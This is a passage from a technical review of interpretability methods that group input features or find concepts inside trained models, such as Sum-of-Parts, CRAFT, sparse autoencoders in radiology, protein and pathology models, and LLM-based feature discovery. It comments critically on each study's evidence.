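To check this, You and colleagues trained other networks to predict the class from the masks alone. A convolutional network reached 0.10 per cent accuracy on Sum-of-Parts masks, which is chance level with 1,000 classes, and 13.40 per cent on FullGrad masks. But a simple linear classifier reached 2.62 per cent on the Sum-of-Parts masks, about 26 times chance. The masks therefore contain some information about the class, as one would expect when a mask roughly follows an object's outline, but far too little to explain an accuracy of 73 per cent.

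Whether people can use the groups is much less certain. In a test described in the appendix, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared explanations for four possible classes and guessed which one the model had predicted. Three workers judged each of 100 images. Sum-of-Parts was among the best methods, but most scored about the same and the error bars were wide. You and colleagues say there was no clear winner. The task also required no expertise beyond recognising everyday objects.

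### Voids and clusters

The mass maps are a better test of usefulness, because cosmologists do not know which structures in a map allow a network to infer $\Omega_m$, the share of matter, and $\sigma_8$, how unevenly matter is spread. You and colleagues, who include cosmologists, labelled the learned groups as voids or clusters and compared their weights. The voids that the model used had an average weight of 50.7 per cent for $\Omega_m$ and 41.5 per cent for $\sigma_8$, compared with 34.0 and 28.5 per cent for clusters. Many voids had a weight of 100 per cent, meaning that the whole prediction came from one group, while most clusters contributed only part of a prediction.

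This agrees with an earlier study, which found that voids matter most in maps with little noise. But the thresholds for labelling a group a void or a cluster are low. For the purity scores, a group counts as a void if more than 60 per cent of its pixels are below the mean and its total is negative. In the similar maps of the FIX benchmark, void and cluster pixels together probably make up a little under 60 per cent of the map, so a group needs hardly more void pixels than average. A group counts as a cluster if 1.5 per cent of its pixels are very bright. If the cosmological analysis used the same thresholds, 98 per cent of a "cluster" could be something else, and its weight may have little to do with the bright spot.

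Voids also cover far more of the sky than clusters, and You et al. wonder whether it is surprising that voids predict better. Giving the network voids and clusters of equal area would test whether area explains the difference.

Even with perfect labels, the explanation would not show how the network uses the features within a group. A cosmologist learns that a certain fifth of the map produced the prediction, but not whether the network used the depth of the void, its shape or the filaments around it. The frozen network is as opaque inside each mask as it was for the full map. The explanation also doesn't show why the attention module proposed that mask.

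### Why the masks belong on the input

Sum-of-Parts runs the original network once per mask, up to 20 times for each prediction. Running the network once on the full image and then averaging its internal features under each mask would take much less computation. Many part-based models do this, which assumes that the features at a bird's wing describe the wing.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) show in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* that this assumption is wrong for modern vision networks. They trained linear classifiers to predict attributes, such as the colour of the bill, from the features of one body part at a time. Their score is the accuracy from the right part minus the accuracy from the wrong parts. DINOv3 scored only 0.019 when they masked its internal features, so the wing predicted the bill almost as well as the head did. The score rose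 to 0.070 when they kept the parts separate from the first layer on. Some of the overlap reflects real correlations, because birds with dark heads often have dark wings. In photographs of faces, where wearing a hat barely predicts smiling, the score was 0.036 with masked features and 0.266 with the parts kept separate.

The same thing happens with chest X-rays. Aniraj and colleagues checked how often the part that best predicted a finding overlapped the area radiologists had outlined for it. For RAD DINO, a network trained on X-rays, the two overlapped in 53 per cent of cases with masks on the internal features and 62 per cent with separate parts. Training the masks together with a second network that received each part separately raised the figure to 76 per cent, from 58 per cent without the second network. A single shared pixel counts as overlap, though, and this training also produced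 larger masks, which may explain some of the gain.

Separating the parts also made them match the annotated body parts of birds more closely. The *adjusted Rand index* between the two groupings, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, rose from 0.50 to 0.74. Training had detailed supervision, since the bird photographs come with 312 yes-or-no attributes instead of a single class label. The second network roughly doubles the computation.

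### Groups that recur from image to image

Sum-of-Parts makes new masks for every photograph, so the third group in one picture need not correspond to the third group in another. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a small set of groups, shared across images, for one class of a frozen image classifier. It compares the network's features at each point of a fine grid with 20 learned prototypes and assigns the point to the most similar one. Ten of the resulting groups can influence the decision, and the other ten contain the irrelevant points. A penalty on long boundaries keeps the groups compact.

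A scorecard then replaces the network. Each group adds points if it covers more than a set share of the image, and the scorecard accepts the image if the total reaches a threshold. One scorecard for "school bus" requires 5 points. An image of a school bus earned 14, for features such as yellow panels and rows of windows, and an image of an ambulance earned 2 for its wheels. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, such scorecards agreed with the classifier 98.4 per cent of the time, with accepted and rejected images given equal weight.

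Most of the rejected images were easy, though. For the five most similar classes, the cards rejected only 62 per cent of the images that the classifier rejected, and for beagles only 16 per cent. The groups correspond loosely to parts that people have annotated, with a normalised mutual information of 0.10 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. This is still 11 to 17 times the score for misplaced masks. Tredowicz and colleagues claim only that the groups recur, not that they match human labels one to one.

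Aniraj and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the groups come from features deep inside the network. In one example, the group described as the top of the head covers 5.2 per cent of a photograph of a beagle but almost none of a photograph of a black dog, even though the black dog's head is plainly visible. The group may reflect the colour of the fur, or the features at the head may carry information about the whole dog, but the name "top of the head" does not distinguish between these possibilities.

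Thirty people studied the cards and six solved examples per class, then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs. They were right 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the card indicated a different answer from the classifier's, they mostly followed the card and were right only 30 per cent of the time.

### Groups of variables in intensive care

For patients in intensive care, a natural grouping may join whole variables instead of stretches of time. A monitor and a laboratory together produce up to a few hundred series per patient, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood glucose. Earlier researchers had sorted these by organ system or by type of measurement, and found that processing each group separately often improved predictions. Sergeev, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series*,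 let training find the groups, which are then the same for every patient:

1. Each variable has its own embedding weights, which turn a reading into a list of numbers.
2. K-means, or a related clustering method, sorts the variables into groups by the similarity of these weights.
3. A small separate network processes each group, and a further network combines the results over time into a prediction.
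4. Training adjusts all the weights, including the embedding weights, to reduce the prediction error.
5. The program sorts the variables again and returns to step 3.

The groups could change so often that the networks in step 3 never settle. Sergeev and colleagues therefore let the centre of each group move only part of the way to its new position, and add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

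$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{average spread within groups}}{\text{average distance between group centres}}$$

The penalty favours tight groups that lie far apart, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Similar weights may not identify variables that belong together. "Not" and "good" have to share a group because they act jointly, but nothing requires the network to embed them similarly. Training also never compares two groupings on the same patients to see which predicts better.

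#### A test with a known answer

Sergeev and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with six variables in three pairs. The label depended on the product of variables 1 and 2 and on the product of 3 and 4, but not on 5 or 6. Over five runs, the adjusted Rand index between the learned and true groups averaged 0.23 (standard deviation 0.51). Random groups averaged 0.00 (standard deviation 0.57). Ordinary k-means, applied to the data instead of the weights, reached 0.04 at best.

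They conclude that the method recovers the true groups, at least from some starting points. With five runs, however, an average of 0.23 is only about one standard error above zero. There are only 15 ways to sort six variables into three pairs, so even a random grouping is sometimes right. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment whether the method works occasionally or does not work at all.

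#### Results for real patients

The real data came from two collections of patient records, HiRID with more than 200 variables and MIMIC-III with far fewer. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and about equal to the share of positive cases for a model that guesses at random. Decompensation here means the patient dies within the next 24 hours.

| Grouping | HiRID: circulatory failure | HiRID: death | MIMIC-III: decompensation | MIMIC-III: death |
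|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.605 | 0.387 | 0.512 |
| By organ | 0.406 | 0.623 | 0.374 | 0.526 |
| By type of measurement | 0.402 | 0.627 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Learned, k-means | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.381 | 0.525 |
| Learned, best of five methods | 0.403 | 0.631 | 0.386 | 0.525 |

Learned groups predict about as well as the experts' groups. It is less clear whether they predict better than no groups, because each figure is an average of only three runs. Of the 20 comparisons between a learned grouping and none, four had a p-value below 0.05, and in one of these the learned grouping was worse. For deaths in MIMIC-III, none of the differences had a p-value below 0.05.

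Decompensation is the only task where the model without groups did best. On this task, the most accurate model with learned groups started with four groups and ended with every variable in one. Sergeev and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can correct a bad initial grouping, which seems fair. A doctor could learn from such a result that the groups did not help with this prediction, but not which variables belong together.

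#### What a physician made of the groups

A medical doctor helped to interpret the groups, which differ a great deal from a grouping by organ. For predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, k-means produced eight groups, five of which contained a single variable, such as temperature or weight. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to rate consciousness, scores eye opening, verbal response and motor response. The eye and verbal scores were in a group with blood pressure and oxygen saturation, labelled "coma status". The motor score was in another group with height, blood glucose and the oxygen content of the air supplied, labelled "hypoxia status". The total score was in a third group.

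For predicting circulatory failure in HiRID, the model learned three groups of one laboratory value each and two very large groups containing everything else. Sergeev and colleagues link the single-value groups to specific emergencies such as a heart attack. They acknowledge that the large groups are hard to interpret, but still find the groups "generally clinically explainable" and suggest that splitting up related variables might help the model link different organ systems.

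Another explanation is that some of these groups are arbitrary. In several cases, the grouping never changed after the start of training. If the embedding weights were random at that point, as they usually are in a new network, the groups were random too, and the rest of the model learned to work with them. A doctor asked to name a list of variables will often find a name, even if the list is arbitrary. Including a few random groups, without telling the doctor which were random, would have shown how meaningful the names were.

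Good predictions are no evidence that a model's groups are the ones an expert would use. Two models with nearly the same accuracy, one with organ groups and one with learned groups, divide the same variables in quite different ways. A hospital that wants both good predictions and groups an expert would use can start training from the organ groups. Sergeev and colleagues tested this, and it worked better than an automatic start in two of the five settings they compared and worse in the other three.

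### Grouping without labels

The methods so far learn from correct answers or, for AtomEx, from a trained classifier's decisions. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (Lifshitz, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents GroupFS, which learns groups from the inputs alone. It assigns each feature to a group and gives each group a gate that can close to exclude it. Training puts features that behave alike in the same group and keeps a group's gate open if its features take similar values in similar samples. It also penalises open gates so that only a few groups remain.

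Lifshitz and colleagues clustered the samples by the selected features and checked the clusters against the true classes. GroupFS was best or tied for best on six of nine datasets. On noisy images of the digits 3 and 8, its accuracy was 83.3 per cent with 51 of the 784 pixels, compared with 72.6 per cent for all pixels. Its top group included the upper left of the digit, where an 8 has a closed loop and a 3 is open. In a survey of school students, the top group contained the questions about alcohol, and another contained the parents' education and the mother's job. The comparison on the nine datasets partly used labels, because the researchers kept the number of groups that gave the highest accuracy. They gave the other methods the same number of features.

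GroupFS learns one grouping for the whole dataset. This suits a survey, and it works for digits because they are all centered in the image, but in chest X-rays a fixed group of pixels would not match any organ consistently across images.

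## Finding concepts inside a trained model

Between its input and output, a trained network computes *activations*, long lists of numbers for each patch of an image or each word of a text. These numbers depend less on position than the pixels of an X-ray do. If the same pattern of activations appears wherever a heart is in view, that pattern can mark the heart in every X-ray. Several methods therefore look for such patterns first, then trace each one back to the pixels or words that produced it, which form a feature group.

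### Concepts as directions

These methods assume that a network represents a recognisable property as a direction in its activations, a *concept direction*. Suppose a network computes three numbers for each patch of an X-ray, and the direction (1, 1, 0) stands for "rib" and (0, 1, 1) for "fluid". A patch with the activation (2, 3, 1) is then twice the first direction plus once the second:

$$2 \times (1,1,0) + 1 \times (0,1,1) = (2,3,1)$$

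The patch shows strong signs of rib and weaker signs of fluid. Reading the numbers one at a time would not reveal this, because both concepts contribute to the 3 in the middle. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) found the same kind of mixing in ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences. Single numbers in a layer clearly matched at most 15 known biological concepts, while learned directions matched up to 143.

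Repeating the calculation for every patch gives a map of "fluid". The patches where its coefficient exceeds a chosen threshold form a mask.

In a real network, the directions are unknown. *Concept activation vectors*, a method from 2017, learn them from labelled examples. A radiologist collects images that show fluid and images that don't, and a linear classifier learns to separate the activations they produce. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents fluid. The derivative of the model's output along it shows whether slightly more "fluid" would raise the probability of, say, heart failure. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object that someone has to know the relevant concepts beforehand and collect images for each one. Their method, *CRAFT*, doesn't need concept labels.

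### How CRAFT works

CRAFT explains one class at a time. For "chain saw", it runs like this:

1. It collects images that the network classifies as chain saws, including any that the network gets wrong.
2. It cuts random crops from them, resizes each crop and records the network's activations, which must not be negative.
3. It looks for a small number of directions whose combinations come as close as possible to all these activations.
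4. It scales the coefficients down at random and measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept.
5. For a single image, it traces each coefficient back to the pixels with an ordinary attribution method and draws one heat map per concept.

Step 3 is a *non-negative matrix factorisation*:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations of one crop, each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and $U$ holds the coefficients. Because the matrices have no negative entries, concepts can add up but never cancel each other out. For chain saws, the directions seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the highest coefficients for that concept and repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer,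 where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

In one of the paper's examples, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT traces the mistake to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people shovelling. An ordinary heat map could have highlighted the astronaut's legs without linking them to ski pants.

The factorisation generally has more than one solution. Suppose two crops have the activations (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The directions for rib and fluid reproduce both exactly, but so do the directions (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2), each of which is a blend of rib and fluid. A third crop that shows only rib, with the activation (1, 1, 0), would rule out the blends, because reproducing it would require a negative amount of one of them. The concepts that CRAFT finds therefore depend on whether some images show one concept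 without the other.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with online participants, who studied explanations and then predicted the network's answers for new images. For huskies and wolves, participants given CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those given none, compared with 1.34 times for the best heat map. For two species of fox, they were 0.87 times as accurate, so the explanations seem to have made their predictions worse. None of these tasks required specialist categories. In surgery, where the categories are organs, CRAFT's maps had a FIXScore of only 0.028.

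### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* looks for thousands of directions at once, across all classes. It is a small network that turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $f_j(x)$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each $d_j$ is a concept direction of length 1. In the simplest version, training minimises

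$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The penalty is necessary because there are usually more directions than numbers in the activation, so many combinations fit equally well. Suppose the autoencoder has the directions for rib and fluid and also (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It could rebuild (2, 3, 1) from the last three, but their coefficients would just be the original numbers, which add up to 6. The coefficients for rib and fluid, with both directions scaled to length 1, add up to about 4.2, so the penalty is lower for the description with two concepts. Instead of using a penalty, many newer versions keep only the few largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

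Sparsity doesn't guarantee that a direction is meaningful. If rib and fluid always appeared together in the same proportion, a single direction for both would have a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones.

### Do the directions match experts' categories?

In radiology, very few directions have passed a test of their meaning. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, and learned 16,384 directions from one of its middle layers. The language model GPT-4o read 50 examples for each direction and described what made it active. A language model then used the description to predict whether the direction would be active in up to 200 other examples. The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of "active" predictions that are right)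 and recall (the share of active cases found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Only 288 directions, or 1.8 per cent, scored above 0.75, while 46 per cent scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. A threshold of 0.75 is not demanding, since answering "active" every time would score 0.67 when half the examples are active. The descriptions that scored above 0.75 included chest tubes and a twisted or calcified aorta, but also the use of the word "however". Language models did all the scoring, so the 1.8 per cent does not reflect radiologists' judgement.

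Protein biology has a ready-made standard in Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators have annotated the parts of known proteins. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared these annotations with 20,480 autoencoder directions from the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. For 233 of 476 concepts, or 48.9 per cent, at least one direction had an F1 above 0.5. The 8-million-parameter version reached 15 to 20 per cent. The best autoencoder produced 2,677 matching pairs of a direction and a concept, so at most 13 per cent of its directions matched any concept.

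These matches are also less exact than they seem, because the study follows Simon and Zou in counting recall by whole protein regions, not by single amino acids. For example, one of Simon and Zou's directions is active on just two amino acids in each region of a certain kind. It detects every such region, so its recall is 1.0, but it covers only 1.1 per cent of the amino acids in them. Used as a mask, it would outline the regions very poorly, with an IoU of about 0.011.

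Controls suggest that the matches aren't accidental. Simon and Zou found no matches with Swiss-Prot's biological concepts after shuffling the protein model's weights. *RumiFold* (2026) reports matches for 13.7 per cent of the directions in another protein model, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained autoencoder. It also notes that a missing annotation counts as an error, so the true shares may be higher.

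Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) involved pathologists more directly in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, a study of prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shapes of its glands. They first learned 2,048 directions from UNI2-h, a general-purpose model of tissue images. They then continued training on 812 tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined various shapes, so that a few directions would predict how many of the three had marked each spot. This gave names to 69 directions. Adding up the directions for one shape produces a map of that shape.

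The table shows how well the maps agreed with outlines drawn by pathologists whose work was not used in that round of training. An AUROC of 1 means that every spot marked by at least two of the three pathologists scores above every other spot, and 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the number of directions that match their own shape better than any other.

| Shape | Directions | AUROC | Range over seven runs | Best match is own shape |
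|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 |
| Cribriform (sieve-like) glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 |
| Cords of cells | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 |
| Solid groups of cells | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour) | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 |

Some directions belong to two or more shapes, so the second column adds up to more than 69. Each direction has only one best match, and for 64 of the 69 that match is a shape the direction was named after. This share is high, but training had selected and adjusted these directions for this purpose. The other 1,979 directions, nearly 97 per cent of the total, have no name.

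In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) showed two pathologists panels of images, each for one direction learned without such guidance from images of bowel tissue, and asked only whether each panel showed a single concept. The pathologists said yes for 82 per cent of the panels. The autoencoder has 49,152 directions, according to its release page (mnhcorp, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*), so they can have seen only a tiny fraction of them.

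The figures of 1.8, 48.9 and 82 per cent measure different things. The first is a share of directions, the second a share of concepts, and the third a share of selected panels. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) sorts every model's directions into the same number of groups before comparing the models, because a model with more directions has more chances to match a concept.

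### Different runs and split concepts

Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different directions if they start from different random numbers. Zafeiriou and colleagues therefore compared seven runs, three of which used independently trained autoencoders. Five of the six maps hardly changed, but the map for comedonecrosis, which relies on five directions, varied widely.

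They reply that the individual directions may differ as long as the maps stay the same. This argument is convincing for named shapes. But every run learned from the pathologists' outlines, which pushed it towards the same six maps, and nothing similar constrained the unnamed directions. When an unfamiliar concept turns up in one autoencoder, it is worth training another to check whether the concept appears again.

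A concept can also be split among several directions. The 2,677 matches in the larger protein model cover 233 concepts, an average of more than eleven matches per concept. Two MAIRA-2 directions have the same description, "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm". An explanation that scores each direction separately would divide the concept's importance between them, just as cutting the gallbladder into five pieces divides its importance.

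Some splits are useful, however. Simon and Zou describe three directions that all match the barrel-shaped part of one family of receptors. One is specific to that family, with an F1 of 0.998, while the other two also respond to similar barrels in other proteins. A biologist might want both the specific direction and the broader ones.

Adding up related directions, as Zafeiriou and colleagues do with 24 of them for cribriform glands, repairs a harmful split if someone knows which directions belong together. Another remedy changes the training. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder has to rebuild the activation from its first few directions alone, then from a larger set that includes them, and so on:

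$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \bigl\lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ directions, and $M$ lists the sizes of the sets. The early directions have to be useful by themselves, which encourages general concepts and discourages fragments. Bouzid and colleagues used this design and still found seven apparent repeats among their 61 best directions.

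### Wrong labels

A language model will describe almost any direction, so a complete set of labels is not evidence that the labels are right. Bouzid and colleagues obtained descriptions for 99.5 per cent of their directions, but nearly half of those descriptions did not help predict when the direction was active. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) relies on a complete set of this kind, in which GPT-5 agents labelled all 16,384 protein directions.

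In the radiology study, GPT-4o read only the text that went with the X-rays, because its ability to interpret such images is in doubt. It could easily miss a concept that was visible in an image but absent from the text. Bouzid and colleagues also tried adding single directions to MAIRA-2's activations to see whether the reports changed as the labels implied. One direction had the label "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" and an F1 of 0.86. In one example, adding it made the report mention a new collapsed lung and new fluid on the left side, but the report did not mention a telephone call. Bouzid and colleagues leave open whether the label is wrong or adding a direction is too crude a test.

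Automatic labels can also understate how interpretable a direction is. The Histoscope software, which rated directions by how well they picked out a single diagnosis, marked 38 of them as mixtures of concepts. The pathologists disagreed with 32 of these labels, mostly because the same tissue structure occurs in several diagnoses.

Pathologists can check a direction's label by looking at the images in which the direction is most active, but tissue is so complex that these images may have many things in common. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) therefore use a second model to generate a series of images in which one direction gets steadily stronger. As they strengthened the direction for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, more of these cells appeared. Such a series isolates a concept much better than a collection of examples, provided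 that the image generator doesn't add other changes.

### From a direction back to the input

How precisely a direction can be located in the input depends on how much of the input each activation describes. ESM-2 has a separate activation for every amino acid, so a direction gives a mask that is exact to the amino acid. Zafeiriou and colleagues average the activations over squares of tissue about 32 micrometres wide (56 by 56 pixels at the resolution the network receives), so their maps can show a region of cribriform glands but not the edge of a single cell. For MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues kept only the last of the 1,369 activations for each X-ray, to avoid interpreting an incomplete image. So a direction for fluid in the chest can't show where in the image the fluid is.

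The activation at one place in an image can carry information from elsewhere, as Aniraj and colleagues found for the wings and bills of birds, so a finer grid would not be enough to locate a concept accurately. A sharp map of "bill" might still include the wing. Comparing the map with experts' outlines, as Zafeiriou and colleagues did, reveals such errors. Without outlines, a researcher can cover everything outside the mapped area, run the network again and check whether the direction is still active.

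### Known concepts or new ones

Sparse autoencoders aren't clearly more accurate than ordinary networks at finding concepts that experts can already outline. On images from another hospital, Zafeiriou and colleagues' autoencoder-based map of cribriform glands had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for an ordinary network trained on the same outlines. The uncertainty of both figures is much larger than the difference. The autoencoder also didn't save the pathologists any work, because naming its directions required their outlines. *ProtSAE* (2025) likewise uses expert annotations in training a protein autoencoder, which should improve the match between its directions and known concepts, but experts must supply the annotations first.

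The network that grades the cancer uses the same 2,048 coefficients, so Zafeiriou and colleagues could test whether its grades depend on the named directions by setting some coefficients to zero. Removing the directions for well-formed glands eliminated 97.6 per cent of the areas graded as pattern 3, the mildest of the three patterns. Removing the named directions for patterns 4 and 5 eliminated 48.7 per cent and 89.9 per cent of the areas with those grades, respectively. Removing random sets of directions that were active equally often had far smaller effects. A separate detector for cribriform glands can find them in an image but can't show that the grading network relies on them. About half of the areas graded as pattern 4 remained after the removal, so part of the network's evidence for that pattern lies in unnamed directions. Some of it may come from glomeruloid glands, which the pathologists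 outlined too rarely to get a reliable set of directions for them.

Discovery has the advantage that nobody has to specify the concept in advance. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a network that classifies galaxies in images from the Euclid space telescope. They measured how strongly each direction correlated with volunteers' answers to the Galaxy Zoo project's questions, and did the same for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation. The first five principal components matched the answers better, with an average correlation of 0.62 against 0.40 for the autoencoder. Over 64 directions, the autoencoder averaged 0.30, principal component analysis 0.18 and random directions 0.04.

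Directions with a high correlation were not always useful for astronomy. In a second network, trained without the volunteers' answers, the autoencoder's average correlation rose to 0.52, mostly because its directions picked out image faults such as overexposed stars.

A concept that is missing from a dataset's labels may still be familiar to experts. Wu and Walmsley argue that sparse autoencoders are better at finding new concepts than known ones, and point to directions that Galaxy Zoo's questions don't cover. But astronomers have long known about one of their examples, the dust lanes across edge-on galaxies. Similarly, Simon and Zou found a group of directions that had no Swiss-Prot label but responded to a familiar family of enzymes.

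Kim and colleagues come closer to a discovery. Among about 10,000 directions learned from 32 types of cancer, they found one for "hobnailing", in which cells bulge from a surface like the heads of nails, and identified it as a sign of mutations in the gene EGFR in lung cancer. Pathologists already had the word, but according to Kim and colleagues nobody had recognised the connection with the mutation. Finding new links between familiar things may be the most promising use of these methods, because experts can check such links without first having to be taught a new concept.

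Results from a search over many directions inside a model need separate confirmation. If a researcher tested 10,000 directions unrelated to a mutation, about 500 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by chance. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tests its search on cases with known answers. The sparse method recovered much of the known tissue structure, while a version without sparsity did no better than chance. The researchers still treat its results for new questions as hypotheses that experts have to validate.

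## Using language models to name features and explain predictions

With concept directions, the language model described patterns that another method had already found. A language model can also find the patterns itself, by reading the raw texts and listing what distinguishes them. When it makes the prediction, it can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. In either case, the wording will be fluent whether or not the content is right, so most of the difficulty lies in checking the content.

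### Finding features by comparing pairs

The simplest way to get features from a language model is to give it the whole dataset and ask. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, object that language models typically get worse as their input gets longer. Their method asks for many small comparisons instead. For a pile of job applications, it works like this:

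1. A small, cheap model (the judge) reads two cover letters. It names each respect in which they differ, in its own words, and picks the letter that has more of it.
2. It does this for thousands of pairs, so that every letter takes part in 40 comparisons.
3. A larger model merges names that mean the same thing into one list of features.
4. A statistical model turns the judge's verdicts into a score for every letter on every feature.
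5. A filter drops the features whose scores are unreliable.

Step 4 is a *choice model*, a standard tool for estimating hidden scores from pairwise choices. Let $\Delta$ be the first letter's score on a feature minus the second letter's. The model assumes that a larger difference makes the judge more likely to mention the feature, and also more likely to pick the right letter once it does:

$$P(\text{judge mentions the feature}) = \sigma\bigl(\log(2\cosh\Delta) + \gamma\bigr)$$

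$$P(\text{judge picks the first letter, given a mention}) = \sigma(\Delta + \beta)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\log(2\cosh\Delta)$ grows with $|\Delta|$, the size of the difference. Each feature has its own $\gamma$, which measures how readily the judge mentions it. The *position bias* $\beta$ measures how much the judge favours whichever letter comes first.

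Suppose the feature is open-source work, with $\gamma = -2$ and $\beta = 0$. If two letters have the same score, the judge mentions open-source work with probability 0.21. If the first letter is ahead by 2, this probability rises to 0.50, and after a mention the judge picks the first letter with probability 0.88. If the judge doesn't mention open-source work, that is therefore mild evidence that the letters are similar in that respect. With $\beta = 0.5$, the judge would pick the first of two equal letters 62 per cent of the time, and the model would attribute the excess over 50 per cent to the order of the letters rather than to the first letter itself.

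A computer then searches for the scores, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Arnaudo and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of items grows, but the proof covers only one feature and assumes that the judge compares every pair. In their test on letters, the judge compared about a fifth of the pairs.

### Recovering planted features

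That test used 200 artificial cover letters for a real job in security software at Google. Arnaudo and colleagues built the letters from templates and planted 16 relevant features in them, such as the applicant's degree, the prestige of the school and the number of products launched. They counted a discovered feature as tracking a planted one if the correlation between their scores was above 0.4.

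The main competing method was to ask GPT-5.4 directly, set to reason at length, to read all 200 letters and write a list of features with scoring instructions. The cheaper GPT-5.4 mini then applied those instructions to each letter. The third column below gives the number of discovered features that mostly measure a single planted feature.

| Method | Planted features tracked | Features that measure one thing | Cost |
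|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, choice model and filter | 16 of 16 | 16 of 21 | $3.45 |
| Direct request | 13 of 16 | 13 of 21 | $0.26 |
| Direct request, each letter scored 20 times | 13 of 16 | 14 of 21 | $3.42 |
| 27 requests with 40 letters each | 12 of 16 | 11 of 23 | $2.35 |
| Pairs, but GPT-5.4 mini scores each letter once | 15 of 16 | 13 of 32 | $3.67 |

Spending more on the direct request did not help, because its list never included the three missing features: the prestige of the school, the prestige of the employer and the number of programming languages. Each is only a name or a digit near the start of the letter, so it is easy to miss among 200 letters. These features are much harder to miss when two applicants differ, for example when one went to MIT and the other to the University of Toledo.

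The last row suggests that the method finds features more through the comparisons than through the statistics. Without the choice model and filter, it still tracks 15 of the 16, but more than half of its features are vague or mixed. The filter removes candidates like "Narrative framing and tone", which the judge mentioned in 16 per cent of comparisons without consistently favouring the same letters. The correction for position bias made almost no difference here because the estimated $\beta$ was 0.005.

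A perfect 16 was also somewhat lucky. When Arnaudo and colleagues resampled the comparisons and merged the names again, the method usually tracked 14 or 15 planted features. In a fairer comparison, which repeated both methods on 50 resampled sets of letters, the method tracked, on average, about two more planted features than the direct request. The advantage is probably real, but a user with a small budget might reasonably prefer to pay 26 cents for 13 features.

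The letters were also easier than most real text, because each planted feature appeared in a phrase written to convey it. No recruiter or other expert judged the names. A program accepted a name if its embedding was close enough to that of the planted feature's name. This shows that the two names are about the same topic, but not that a recruiter would use the feature.

### What persuades people in online debates

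On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Arnaudo and colleagues ran the method on 300 pairs of a post and a reply from the forum. After merging features and removing those that described the original post, they had 29 left, including "Concrete illustration" and "Counterexample use". They then used a simple weighted sum of the scores to predict which of two replies to the same post had changed the poster's mind, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

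| Features | Number | Accuracy on 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built by earlier researchers | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Discovered from pairs | 29 | 62.6% |
| Discovered from pairs, after the filter | 16 | 62.1% |
| Embedding of the text | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Suggested by GPT-5.4 without any data | 16 | 61.3% |
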